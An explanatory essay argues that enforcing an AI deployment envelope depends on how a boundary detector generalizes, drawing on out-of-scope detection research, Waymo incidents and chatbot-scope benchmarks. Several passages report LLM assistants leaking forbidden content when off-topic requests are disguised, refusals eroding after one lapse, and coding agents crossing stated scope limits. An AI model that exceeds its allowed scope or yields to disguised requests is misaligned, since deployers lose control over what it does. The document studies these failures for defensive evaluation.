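# Why recognizing the edge of a deployment envelope is itself a generalization problem

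## Why a restricted deployment still depends on generalization

The deployment envelope of an AI system is the set of situations in which its developers intend it to operate. A warehouse robot's envelope might be one building, and a customer-service chatbot's might be one company's products. Inputs inside the envelope are in scope, and all others are out of scope. Restricting a system to an envelope appeals to developers because a machine-learning system learns its behavior from examples, and nobody can predict with much confidence how it will behave in situations unlike those examples. Generalization is behaving correctly on new inputs, and the restriction seems to spare developers from relying on it heavily.

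A restricted deployment needs a boundary detector to enforce its limits by deciding whether each input is in scope. The detector may be a written rule, a sensor, a separate model or the system itself. When the detector rejects an input, the system abstains (declines to answer or act) and a fallback takes over. The fallback may be a refusal, a full stop or a handover to a person.

Suppose a chain of garages puts an AI assistant on its telephone line, with a deployment envelope limited to booking, moving and cancelling appointments. A caller says that the brakes went soft on the motorway and asks whether it is safe to drive home. The garage wants the detector to reject this request and the fallback to put the caller through to a mechanic. If the detector misses the request, the assistant may improvise reassuring advice. If it rejects an ordinary booking, which is a false alarm, a mechanic has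 to take a call that the assistant could have handled. Recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that the detector catches, so it equals one minus the miss rate.

Assistants like this exist, and their detectors often miss out-of-scope requests and flag in-scope ones. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day, with handover to a human agent as one possible fallback. They labeled 6,492 real requests from past conversations and tested a language model fine-tuned for the task. When that model judged every request, its recall on out-of-scope requests was 0.698, so it missed about 30% of them. Its precision was 0.508, so about half of the requests it flagged were in scope.

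### The argument in steps

The case that a restriction still relies on generalization is short.

1. Developers train and test a system, detector included, on a finite number of cases.
2. Use brings cases that nobody listed. At the garage, some of these are bookings in unfamiliar words and some have nothing to do with bookings.
3. The restriction protects callers only if the detector marks the requests that have nothing to do with bookings as out of scope, before the assistant responds to them.
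4. The detector's builders could not give it examples of requests that they had not thought of.
5. So the restriction holds only if the detector is right about inputs unlike any it was built on.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is hard to dispute. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) call such shifts the norm in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, citing medical images from different hospitals' machines and speech in different accents. Broader training helps, but Plaut observes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the world keeps changing, so a system may eventually encounter a situation that was not possible when its developers trained it.

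The fourth step still applies at the garage even if a rule rejects everything except a short list of permitted requests. Such a rule rejects unforeseen requests by default, and it works well where it refers to something a sensor measures directly, such as the time of day. But a telephone call doesn't arrive labeled "booking", so some component has to categorize the caller's words before the rule can apply. At the garage that component is a learned model, and the rule is only as reliable as the model's categorization. For example, a caller who says "I'd like to bring it in Friday, the brakes are a bit soft, it'll be fine till then, right?" has made both a permitted request and a dangerous one.

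The training method that Zaera and colleagues used shows what the fourth step means in practice. They had no out-of-scope requests to train on, so they manufactured some: they took a genuine in-scope request, offered the model a handful of categories that did not fit it, and labeled the combination out of scope. What the model learned about the outside, it learned from rearranged pieces of the inside. (There are formal limits on how far any such learning can reach.)

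The restriction therefore shifts the reliance on generalization from the assistant to the detector. The garage now relies on the detector to recognize strange requests, rather than on the assistant to handle them well. Adding a second detector to watch the first would only shift the reliance again. Plaut makes the same point about using one AI system to supervise another, since the original problem returns if the supervisor generalizes wrongly.

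Relying on a detector may still help, because the detector has a smaller job than the assistant would have. To handle the brake question, it only has to detect that the question is not about an appointment, which requires no knowledge of brakes, and the same fallback works for every rejected request. Its builders can also accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses, which is not an option for a system that must give a substantive answer. The five steps do not settle whether these advantages make the detector's generalization easier to get right than the assistant's, which is an empirical and mathematical question.

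### Three meanings of "outside"

So far, "outside" has meant outside the intended conditions. Engineers and researchers also use the word in two other senses, and switching between the senses causes much confusion.

An input can be outside in the sense of being unlike the training data. The usual term is out-of-distribution, or OOD: the input comes from a different source than the examples the model learned from. An input can also be outside the model scope, which Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define as the set of inputs that a particular model gets right. In symbols,

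D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's output for the input x and Ω(x) is the correct output. Two models trained on the same data will usually have different scopes. Somewhat earlier, Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, described much the same region under the name "generalization envelope", together with a detector that computes a score for each input and rejects it when the score reaches a threshold. Despite the name, their envelope concerns what a network in fact handles correctly, and the deployment envelope concerns what its developers intend it to handle.

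The intended conditions and the training data come apart easily. If the garage starts to service hydrogen vans, a booking for one is in scope from that day on, though no training example mentions hydrogen. In the other direction, old call recordings are full of people asking mechanics for advice, and an assistant trained on those recordings will find the brake question entirely familiar. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, ran into this with a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They wrote down the intended conditions, chiefly a cone of permitted positions and angles on the approach, and checked an existing training set against the cone. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images, about 64%, were inside it. Had they kept the rest, a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have learned to treat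 a large body of out-of-scope images as normal. (They removed them.)

Training data and model scope differ too, because a model can be right about inputs unlike its training data and wrong about inputs that resemble it. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of the pictures in a standard image-recognition test, their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected all the brightened pictures as unlike the training data would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The researchers also simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, using their knowledge of where each image came from. Across 27 test sets and two network designs, this detector still let errors through, because networks also err on images of the kind they trained on. It did best on images from entirely new categories, where it typically missed more than 7% of the network's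 errors. It missed more on altered or deliberately manipulated images.

The intended conditions and the model scope can also differ. The assistant may book "not this Friday, the one after" for the wrong day, which is an in-scope error, or it may correctly explain a dashboard warning light, which it was never meant to do. The runway experiment gives a rough measure of how closely the two match. Dario and colleagues tested the model on 2,212 images of new runways, and it erred on 20.2% of them. A monitor that checked the aircraft's position and angles against the cone rejected about a fifth of the images. The published rates imply that the model was wrong on roughly 22% of the rejected images and just under 20% of the accepted ones. For this model, the edge of the intended conditions barely predicted where errors would occur. However, the rejected images still showed runways, only from unusual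 positions, and a boundary farther out might have separated good performance from bad more cleanly.

If the aim is to stop bad outputs, the model scope is the boundary that matters, and Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge detectors against it. A perfect detector of this kind would accept x whenever f(x) = Ω(x) and reject it otherwise, so it would have to identify correctly, for every possible input, whether the model is right. If a model that answers yes-or-no questions had such a detector, we could keep the model's answer when the detector accepts and reverse it when the detector rejects, and the combined system would never make a mistake. For these questions, building a perfect detector is therefore no easier than building a perfect model. The argument doesn't extend to tasks with more than two possible answers, since a rejection rules out one answer without supplying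 the right one. Dario and colleagues call the model scope "purely theoretical" because drawing it would require knowing the correct output for every input in advance.

Real detectors only approximate the edge of the deployment envelope. Many treat the model's own uncertainty as a sign that an input is outside it, and Li and colleagues explain why this can fail. A classifier that has learned only to separate cats from dogs may label an airplane with full confidence if the airplane shares the feature the classifier uses to tell the two animals apart.

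### How much harm gets through

The value of a restriction depends on a product of three numbers. Let o be the share of inputs that are out of scope, m the miss rate, and b the rate of bad behavior among the missed inputs. Then

harm from outside inputs = o × m × b.

Errors on in-scope inputs come on top of this, and the detector of the deployment envelope does nothing about them.

Suppose 2% of the garage's calls are out of scope and the assistant, without a detector, would respond badly to 20% of those. Out of 100,000 calls, 2,000 would be out of scope and 400 would get bad responses. A detector with a miss rate of 30%, close to the figure that Zaera and colleagues measured, would let 600 of the out-of-scope calls through. The number of bad responses among those 600 depends on which calls the detector misses.

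| Case | m | b | Bad outcomes per 100,000 calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100% | 20% | 400 | 0.4% |
| Detector, independent errors | 30% | 20% | 120 | 0.12% |
| Detector, correlated errors | 30% | 60% | 360 | 0.36% |
| Detector, worst possible overlap | 30% | 67% | 400 | 0.4% |

The detector has the same miss rate in the last three rows. If its errors are independent of the assistant's, the missed calls are a representative sample of the out-of-scope calls, and the restriction removes 70% of the harm. If 60% of the missed calls go wrong, it removes 10%. In the worst case, the detector misses every call that the assistant would mishandle, and the restriction removes none of the harm.

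In the 60% case, the detector misses 360 of the 400 calls that end badly, or 90%. Its average miss rate is only 30% because it misses a much smaller share of the harmless calls.

There are ordinary reasons to expect some overlap. The caller who wraps a brake question inside a booking request makes it hard for the detector to see anything unusual, and the same wrapping makes it easy for the assistant to confirm Friday and say that all will be fine. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic for any two fallible judges. If they err at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both err together at the rate

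p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the joint error rate if the judges err independently. The actual joint rate can be much higher, though it cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂. With error rates of 10% and 5%, judges fail together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent and 5% of the time if their errors overlap as much as possible.

With the garage's 30% and 20% in the formula, the 60% case corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65. Measured correlations between language models have tended to be lower. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same factual claims and read each verdict from the model's internal activity. On false claims, errors correlated at 0.36 on average between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At those correlations, the garage would have about 215 to 250 bad outcomes, so the detector would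 remove about 40% of the harm, well short of 70%. The comparison is loose, because the study paired models judging the same claim, while the garage pairs a detector with an assistant responding to the same caller. It still suggests that the independent row of the table is optimistic.

A detector from another supplier would help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that errors correlate more strongly between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. But some of the overlap in errors comes from the inputs, and changing suppliers doesn't remove that. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of a language model tried to infer what a teammate was thinking in the card game Hanabi. Some teammates were harder to read than others, and this shared difficulty alone was enough to predict joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times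 the rate expected if errors were independent.

A developer also cannot measure the three numbers once and then multiply them, because they are not constants. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call the hope of doing so "illusory". They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and paired it with a separate emergency-braking monitor, which they left unchanged while the driver improved. Between an early and a late version of the driver, in the lightest traffic, crashes without the monitor fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometer. The share of crashes the monitor prevented also fell, from 76% to 57%, because the better driver had learned to avoid the easy hazards, leaving the monitor with the hard ones. With the monitor on, the car crashed slightly more often with the better driver than with the worse one. Averaged over all traffic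 conditions, applying the old prevention rate to the new driver would have underestimated crashes by 39%.

The simulated car was far less safe than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect can happen, not that it is common. Because it can happen, the garage should measure b again for each new version of the assistant, even if the detector hasn't changed.

### The price of false alarms

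A detector can reach a miss rate of zero by rejecting everything, so the miss rate means little without knowing how often the detector rejects in-scope inputs. If a is the share of in-scope inputs that it rejects, false alarms make up (1 − o) × a of all inputs. Because o is usually small, there can be many false alarms even when a is low. If the garage's detector rejects 5% of ordinary bookings, it raises 4,900 false alarms per 100,000 calls. With independent errors, the detector prevents 280 bad outcomes, which is about 18 false alarms for each one prevented. In the 60% case, it prevents 40, which is more than 120 false alarms for each.

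*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this accounting with three quantities: the safety gain (the hazard that the detector removes), the residual hazard (the hazard that remains) and the availability cost (the useful work lost to the detector's interventions). Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unguarded model, so if that total is known, either one can be calculated from the other, but the availability cost has to be measured separately.

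In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues chained together three monitors, one for each meaning of "outside", and the share of images with an undetected error fell from 20.2% to 10.5%. The monitors also rejected images that the model had handled correctly, which made up 31.1% of all images. In total, they rejected about 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have cut undetected errors to about 12%, so most of the improvement came from the number of rejections, and only a little from the monitors' ability to pick out the images the model got wrong. The monitors were deliberately simple, and the one that used the model's internal activity rejected far fewer correctly handled images than the other two for nearly the same safety gain. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the remaining availability is too low for safety-critical use.

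False alarms can also be dangerous, because a fallback is safe only in the circumstances its designers had in mind. Terrosi and colleagues mention self-driving cars that brake hard for no reason and get hit from behind, which happens often in road tests of some vehicles. At the garage, a caller trying to book a brake inspection might be needlessly transferred to a mechanic who is under a car, and hang up.

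## Boundaries written as conditions: roads and assigned tasks

Some boundaries need no learning, and they are the strongest objection to the argument that a restriction relies on generalization. A geofence stops a delivery robot at the edge of a mapped area, whether the street beyond is ordinary or under a meter of snow. A governor caps a truck's speed. A telephone menu accepts the digits 1 to 4. An allow-list lets a software agent (a language model that acts through tools) call three named tools and no others. Engineers can build all of these without examples of what lies outside the boundary.

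### What an exact check covers

A rule of this kind takes a few measurements of a situation and compares them with a fixed list or range. If g(x) stands for the measurements of situation x (a position, a speed, the name of a tool) and S for the permitted values, the rule accepts x when

g(x) ∈ S

and rejects it otherwise. The check is exact as long as a sensor or program supplies g(x) reliably and S settles every possible value, including values that nobody has imagined. It must also run outside the learned model, so that nothing the model outputs can change the verdict. Engineers can verify such a boundary by reading the rule and testing the sensor. Satellite positioning may be several meters off, for example, but they can measure the error and draw the geofence that much further in.

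Two situations with the same g(x) get the same verdict, however much they differ in other ways, so the condition can't detect novelty in anything g leaves out. For example, if g doesn't account for flooding, a flooded street inside the geofence gets the same verdict as a dry one.

Suppose the garage gives its telephone assistant an allow-list of four tools, for reading the calendar and for making, moving and cancelling appointments. The assistant then can't order parts or charge a credit card, whatever a caller says. But it can still cancel every appointment on Friday, and it can tell the caller with soft brakes to drive home, because speaking doesn't require a tool call. A telephone menu ("press 1 for appointments") wouldn't catch that caller either. It recognizes digits exactly, but callers have to sort their own requests, and someone who wants the brakes looked at on Friday will reasonably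 press 1.

Engineers can make the rules finer. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a study of permission systems for agents, treats a fixed list of tools for each task as the easy, coarse way to check an agent's actions. It describes two finer systems, Progent and PAuth. Progent applies rules to the arguments of a tool call as well as to the tool's name, so the garage could allow cancellations only for the caller's own number. However, a language model writes and updates Progent's rules, so the enforcement is exact but the choice of rule depends on a learned component. PAuth derives its limits from the user's task and checks where each value in a call came from. In its tests, all 634 adversarial calls triggered a request for the user's permission. Legitimate work went through without interruption in all 100 tasks when the task descriptions spelled out the details, and in 71 of 100 with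 the users' original wording. This kind of exactness takes effort, since somebody has to say precisely what the task includes.

In the product o × m × b, o is the out-of-scope share, m is the miss rate, and b is the rate of bad behavior among misses. An exact rule about inputs reduces m to zero for the one kind of departure it measures. An exact rule about actions caps the damage without changing m.

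Few envelopes can be defined by measurements like these. *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023) points out that a formal specification can set clear limits on the use of conventional software, but that such limits are hard to set for a program that classifies images. For example, nobody can write "there is a pedestrian in the picture" as a condition on pixel values.

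The training data cannot stand in for the missing specification, because inputs that don't appear in it can still be in scope, as the garage's bookings for hydrogen vans were. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a detector fitted to pictures of birds in trees, which may reject a bird in snow that users want the system to handle. So developers describe the intended conditions in ordinary words, and something then has to judge whether each input fits the description.

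### The operational design domain

Driverless cars have the most developed envelope of this type. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls it the operational design domain, or ODD. Its standard J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions that an automated driving system is designed for. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

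J3016 also ranks systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to drive when the system issues a request to intervene. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within a restricted area or set of conditions and must reach a safe stop without anyone's help. This description of Level 4 comes from a footnote in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Waymo's robotaxis, which operate in several American cities, are Level 4 systems.

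The conditions in an ODD differ a good deal in how a car can check them.

| Condition | What the car or its operator can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Position against a map | Changes since the last map update |
| Speed | Wheel speed against a cap | Whether that speed suits the situation |
| Time | A clock | Anything unusual about that day |
| Weather | Forecasts, cameras and other sensors | Whether the water ahead is too deep |
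| Road works | Lists of planned closures, cameras | Unlisted works, cones that someone has moved |
| Emergency scenes | Cameras, microphones, remote staff | What a firefighter's gesture means |

Place, speed and time are matters of rule. The other conditions need perception, and often judgment about what the perceived thing implies for driving.

If the edge of a car's ODD is on the map, the route planner never plans a trip across it. Staff can close part of the service area before a storm arrives. An edge that appears mid-trip, such as a row of cones, is harder to handle because the car itself has to detect it in time. The Level 4 system must then bring the car to what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping safely is easier at a quiet curb than in a freeway lane.

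Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program self-driving vehicles to stop when uncertain and ask for remote assistance. The remote assistant gives information or advice, but the automated system still does the driving, unlike in a Level 3 handover, where the person takes the wheel.

### Four failures on the road

Official records from 2025 and 2026 show driverless cars failing at each of these stages. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to the company's account in the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt, The Washington Times (2026) reported from San Antonio.

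Waymo reported a defect that could make its cars slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on faster roads. The main problem was therefore the missing connection between detector and fallback, rather than detection. The envelope was also too broad by the company's own later standard. On the day of the accident, Waymo began to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and map changes. It applied this interim remedy to all 3,791 recalled vehicles.

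The remedy replaces a judgment about water with a rule about places and weather. The cars can follow this rule exactly, but it keeps them off many roads that turn out to be dry and doesn't protect them from a burst water main on a clear day. A rule can be precise without tracking the danger closely, and how closely this one does depends on weather forecasts.

The second failure involves road works. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that in Phoenix, one of its cars on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added what it called improved awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes these events to the software failing to recognize the construction zone, prioritizing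 the avoidance of other hazards, or both. Under the second explanation, the software may have recognized the zone but treated entering it as less dangerous than the other hazards, a problem that better detection would not fix.

The Phoenix zones were planned in advance, so with a sufficiently current list of closures, the cars could have identified them by rule. Waymo's remedy includes identifying planned zones better, along with software that recognizes construction more reliably and slows the car when it may be in such a zone. The measures Waymo took after the closed ramps in Phoenix did not prevent the errors among cones in California a month later, which also bears on generalization. The errors came in clusters, six cars in one city and seven in another, as one would expect when a whole fleet runs the same software.

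An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, showed a weakness in the fallback. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out, and an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles, evidently with human drivers, also passed it, and nobody crashed. The NTSB calls its findings preliminary.

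Stopped school buses are common on city streets and well within the intended conditions. The car had stopped correctly, and its uncertainty triggered the right procedure, but a person viewing the scene from another state then got an easy question wrong. Handing a case to a human doesn't guarantee a correct decision, because humans make mistakes too.

The incident also came after a software update that was supposed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether that recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The problem therefore continued after the fix, although that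 count is not a rate, and the period since the fix probably includes more school days than the period before it.

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put traffic signals out across much of the city. Waymo had anticipated dark signals, which its cars treat as four-way stops. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that, by the company's count, the cars got through 7,000 of them successfully. But the cars occasionally ask remote staff for confirmation. The blackout produced more of these requests than Waymo could answer, and the company eventually directed its fleet to pull over, as Smart Cities Dive reported. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. Koopman told Fortune that this looked like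 an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

This kind of fallback can quickly become overloaded. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 cars each pass 30 signals an hour, and on a normal day one pass in 1,000 leads to a question. Remote staff then get 30 questions an hour. If a blackout raises the proportion to one in 20, they get 1,500. Each question may be sensible, but a staff large enough for ordinary days cannot keep up because the unusual conditions affect every car at once.

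These cases came to light because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often driverless cars mishandle the edges of their domain. Outsiders also can't easily find out how often people step in. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven American operators, including Waymo and Tesla, how often this happens, and all seven declined to say.

### "Only banking questions"

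A company that wants a language-model assistant to do one job usually tells it so in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the conversation. If the instruction is "Answer only banking questions", whether a question qualifies depends on what the words mean, what the customer wants and what the bank intended. As with the garage's calls, no sensor measures this the way one can measure a position against a geofence.

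Philosophers of law call such terms open-textured. H. L. A. Hart's example in *The Concept of Law* (1961) is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, because those who made the rule hadn't considered the case. Banking has many similar cases. A customer may ask how to take over the account of a parent with dementia, which is partly a question of law. Another may want help with compound interest, which could be for a loan or for homework. The bank can settle any of these cases by adding a sentence to the prompt, but new ones will keep arriving.

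Applying the boundary can even require the expertise it is meant to exclude. The Alan Turing Institute's *Out-of-Domain Detection* describes a chatbot for managing diabetes that should turn away questions about unrelated conditions. Diabetes often damages the nerves in the feet, so numb toes may come from the diabetes or from something unrelated. A doctor would want to examine the patient before deciding which.

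To measure performance, researchers simplify the boundary into one they can score. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) treats on-task requests as draws from one distribution and looks for requests from outside it. This makes the problem tractable, although a request can be unfamiliar without being out of scope. Earlier datasets had small classifiers match each short command to an intent from a fixed list, or to none. More recent tests give a general-purpose model a system prompt, as companies do, and count the requests it accepts and refuses.

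*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt lists allowed and forbidden behavior and supplies a fallback reply, rules for resisting manipulation and worked examples. The researchers kept an on-task request only if all three annotators placed it inside the assistant's job. For plain off-task requests, they took 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark. They then had a language model rewrite each question to look like the assistant's normal business while still asking the same thing. An automatic comparison found the original content intact in 98.55% of the rewrites.

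The English results for some of the models, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | On-task requests accepted | Plain off-task requests refused | Disguised off-task requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
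| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and two of them nearly solved the test, so the task is within reach of language models. But a model's success on plain requests did not reliably predict its success on disguised ones. Qwen-3 refused nearly every exam question as written but let through about 71% of them when they were disguised. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because a plain exam question looks harmless while a disguised one resembles an attempt at manipulation.

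The test is easier than a real deployment because requiring annotators to agree unanimously removed borderline cases like the toy cars, so the acceptance rates apply only to clear cases. It is also harder, because Lei and colleagues' overall score gives disguised requests the same weight as plain ones, which would suit a service under attack better than the garage's telephone line. Their figures count misses whether or not they cause harm, and a bank's assistant that answers a chemistry question has hurt nobody. The researchers argue that a model that cannot keep to such an obvious limit should not be trusted with subtler ones.

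Two further experiments suggest that the models often had the ability to find the boundary but failed to use it. In the first, the researchers added a line after the user's message telling the model to disregard the text above and return to its system prompt. Llama-3.3 went from refusing 4% of disguised requests to refusing 85%, and its acceptance of on-task requests barely changed. The added line could not have taught the model what banking is, so the ability was probably already there. The same line worked less well for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which refused 94% of disguised requests but accepted only 57% of legitimate ones.

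In the second experiment, the researchers first gave a human-resources assistant a disguised off-task request that they knew it would accept, then tested it again. Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-task requests before this lapse and 53% after it. Mistral kept refusing plain requests, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%. A miss rate measured on single requests may therefore be much lower than the rate later in a conversation where the assistant has already accepted an off-task request.

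The way a limit is stated also matters for software agents. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that three coding agents made out-of-scope changes in 13, 54 and 24 of 128 tasks, and in none once the request spelled out its scope. However, in *ScopeBench* (2026), agents under pressure to reach a goal still crossed stated limits in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

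### When the forbidden topic is next door

Companies worry more about requests close to their own business, such as a bank customer asking for investment advice, than about unrelated ones like exam questions. In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) invented eight organizations in fields such as healthcare, finance and car-making, and gave each a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The carmaker's chatbot, for instance, may quote published safety ratings but may not mention competitors. Seven models correctly handled 97% to 100% of plain permitted requests, but only 13% to 40% of plain forbidden requests and 3% to 21% of forbidden requests that the researchers had disguised.

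GPT-5 refused 98% of plain off-task requests in the earlier test but scored 13% on plain forbidden requests. This is probably partly because forbidden requests are closer to the chatbot's business. Scoring also explains some of the gap, because Choi and colleagues counted a response as correct only if the chatbot explicitly refused and kept to the policy, so a polite change of subject could count as a failure. But many of the failures were real violations, since 61% to 65% of the commercial models' wrong responses to disguised requests contained a refusal followed by the forbidden content.

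Adding a small, separate classifier to screen requests before they reached the chatbot made it much more likely that forbidden ones would be stopped. Correct handling of plain forbidden requests rose to about 97% for every chatbot tested, and of disguised ones to between 54% and 61%. But the classifier also blocked many permitted requests that Choi and colleagues had written to sound forbidden. GPT-5 handled 97% of these correctly on its own and 37% with the classifier in place. One blocked request came from a caller who needed the number of the cardiac unit because a colleague had collapsed with chest pain. The classifier seems to have reacted to the topic more than to the request.

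Training looks more promising than screening in one respect. When the researchers trained a model on seven of the organizations and tested it on the eighth, a telecom company, correct handling of disguised forbidden requests rose from 0% to about 60%, with little loss on permitted ones. This shows that some of what the model learned about respecting boundaries transferred to new rules. But the telecom company also had a written policy, and the test used the same six types of disguise, so the result doesn't show whether the learning transfers to new types.

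More recent models have improved at following one rule at a time. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models current in spring 2026 on the policies of 30 simulated companies. The five models in this comparison erred 2% to 4% of the time when a request involved a single policy, and 16% to 49% of the time when it involved several. GPT-5.5 did best and DeepSeek-V3.2 worst. Longer requests were hardly more error-prone than shorter ones, so length does not explain the difference.

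Mixed requests are common. In 1,000 human-labeled cases from deployed chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that 47.6% involved more than one policy, and that these went wrong about three times as often as the others. They also put 30 mixed requests to each of three public chatbots, run for Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 answers incorrect. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these rates overstate the errors in ordinary traffic. When a model wrote test requests from the same companies' policies without the researchers' method, the error rate was about 4%. However, their automatic judge may understate errors, since it missed 30% of those that human reviewers found.

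When a chatbot made a mistake, it usually either revealed the forbidden information along with the permitted part or withheld both. This is a problem for any detector that accepts or rejects whole inputs, because the edge of the envelope can fall in the middle of a sentence. The garage's caller with the Friday booking and the soft brakes should get the appointment and also be put through to a mechanic. Accepting the whole request leaves the assistant to handle the brakes, and rejecting it loses the booking.

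## How learned detectors recognize unfamiliar inputs, and what they miss

When nobody can write the edge of the envelope as a condition, developers can train a model to learn it from examples. They usually have many examples from inside the envelope and few or none from outside, so most learned detectors measure how unfamiliar an input is compared with the inside examples and reject inputs that are too unfamiliar. An unfamiliar input may still be in scope, as the garage's first booking for a hydrogen van was, but a program can at least compute unfamiliarity.

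### From a score to a decision

A detector of this kind computes a score s(x) for each input x, with higher scores for less familiar inputs, and rejects x when s(x) is above a threshold t. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives this as the basic form of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and notes that the score need not be a probability, since only its ranking of inputs matters.

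To set the threshold, developers score some in-scope inputs that they kept out of training, and choose t so that a fixed share α of them scores higher:

P(s(x) > t | x is in scope) = α.

If the garage holds out 10,000 ordinary bookings and will tolerate false alarms on 1% of them, it sets the threshold t just below the hundredth-highest score. It needs no out-of-scope calls to do this. But the procedure controls only false alarms, and only while callers keep booking much as before. The miss rate depends on what share of out-of-scope calls score above t, and the garage can't work that out from its bookings.

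Researchers often compare scoring methods without fixing a threshold, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scoring has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a method that always scores unfamiliar inputs higher has an AUROC of 1.

### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

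The simplest score uses a classifier's own confidence. Suppose a model sorts the garage's calls into bookings, changes and cancellations, and assigns each category c a probability p(c | x). The score is

s(x) = 1 − max_c p(c | x).

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to subtract the classifier's highest category probability from 1. A call that gets 0.98 for "booking" scores 0.02, and one split 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 among three categories scores 0.60. A higher score suggests an unfamiliar input, because the classifier should be undecided when an input belongs to no category. Li and colleagues found that this score still does about as well as more elaborate ones on standard tests.

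However, classifiers can have low confidence on familiar inputs and high confidence on unfamiliar ones. Many pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, show several objects. Li and colleagues found that classifiers had such low confidence on these pictures that the AUROC for distinguishing them from pictures of new categories was only about 0.6. Across 14 image models, confidence-based scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average, at thresholds that rejected 5% of familiar ones. The problem also occurs with text. A language model that classified whether one sentence follows from another was right 96% of the time on its own dataset, but at the same 5% setting its confidence scores missed more than 90% of the inputs from two other datasets.

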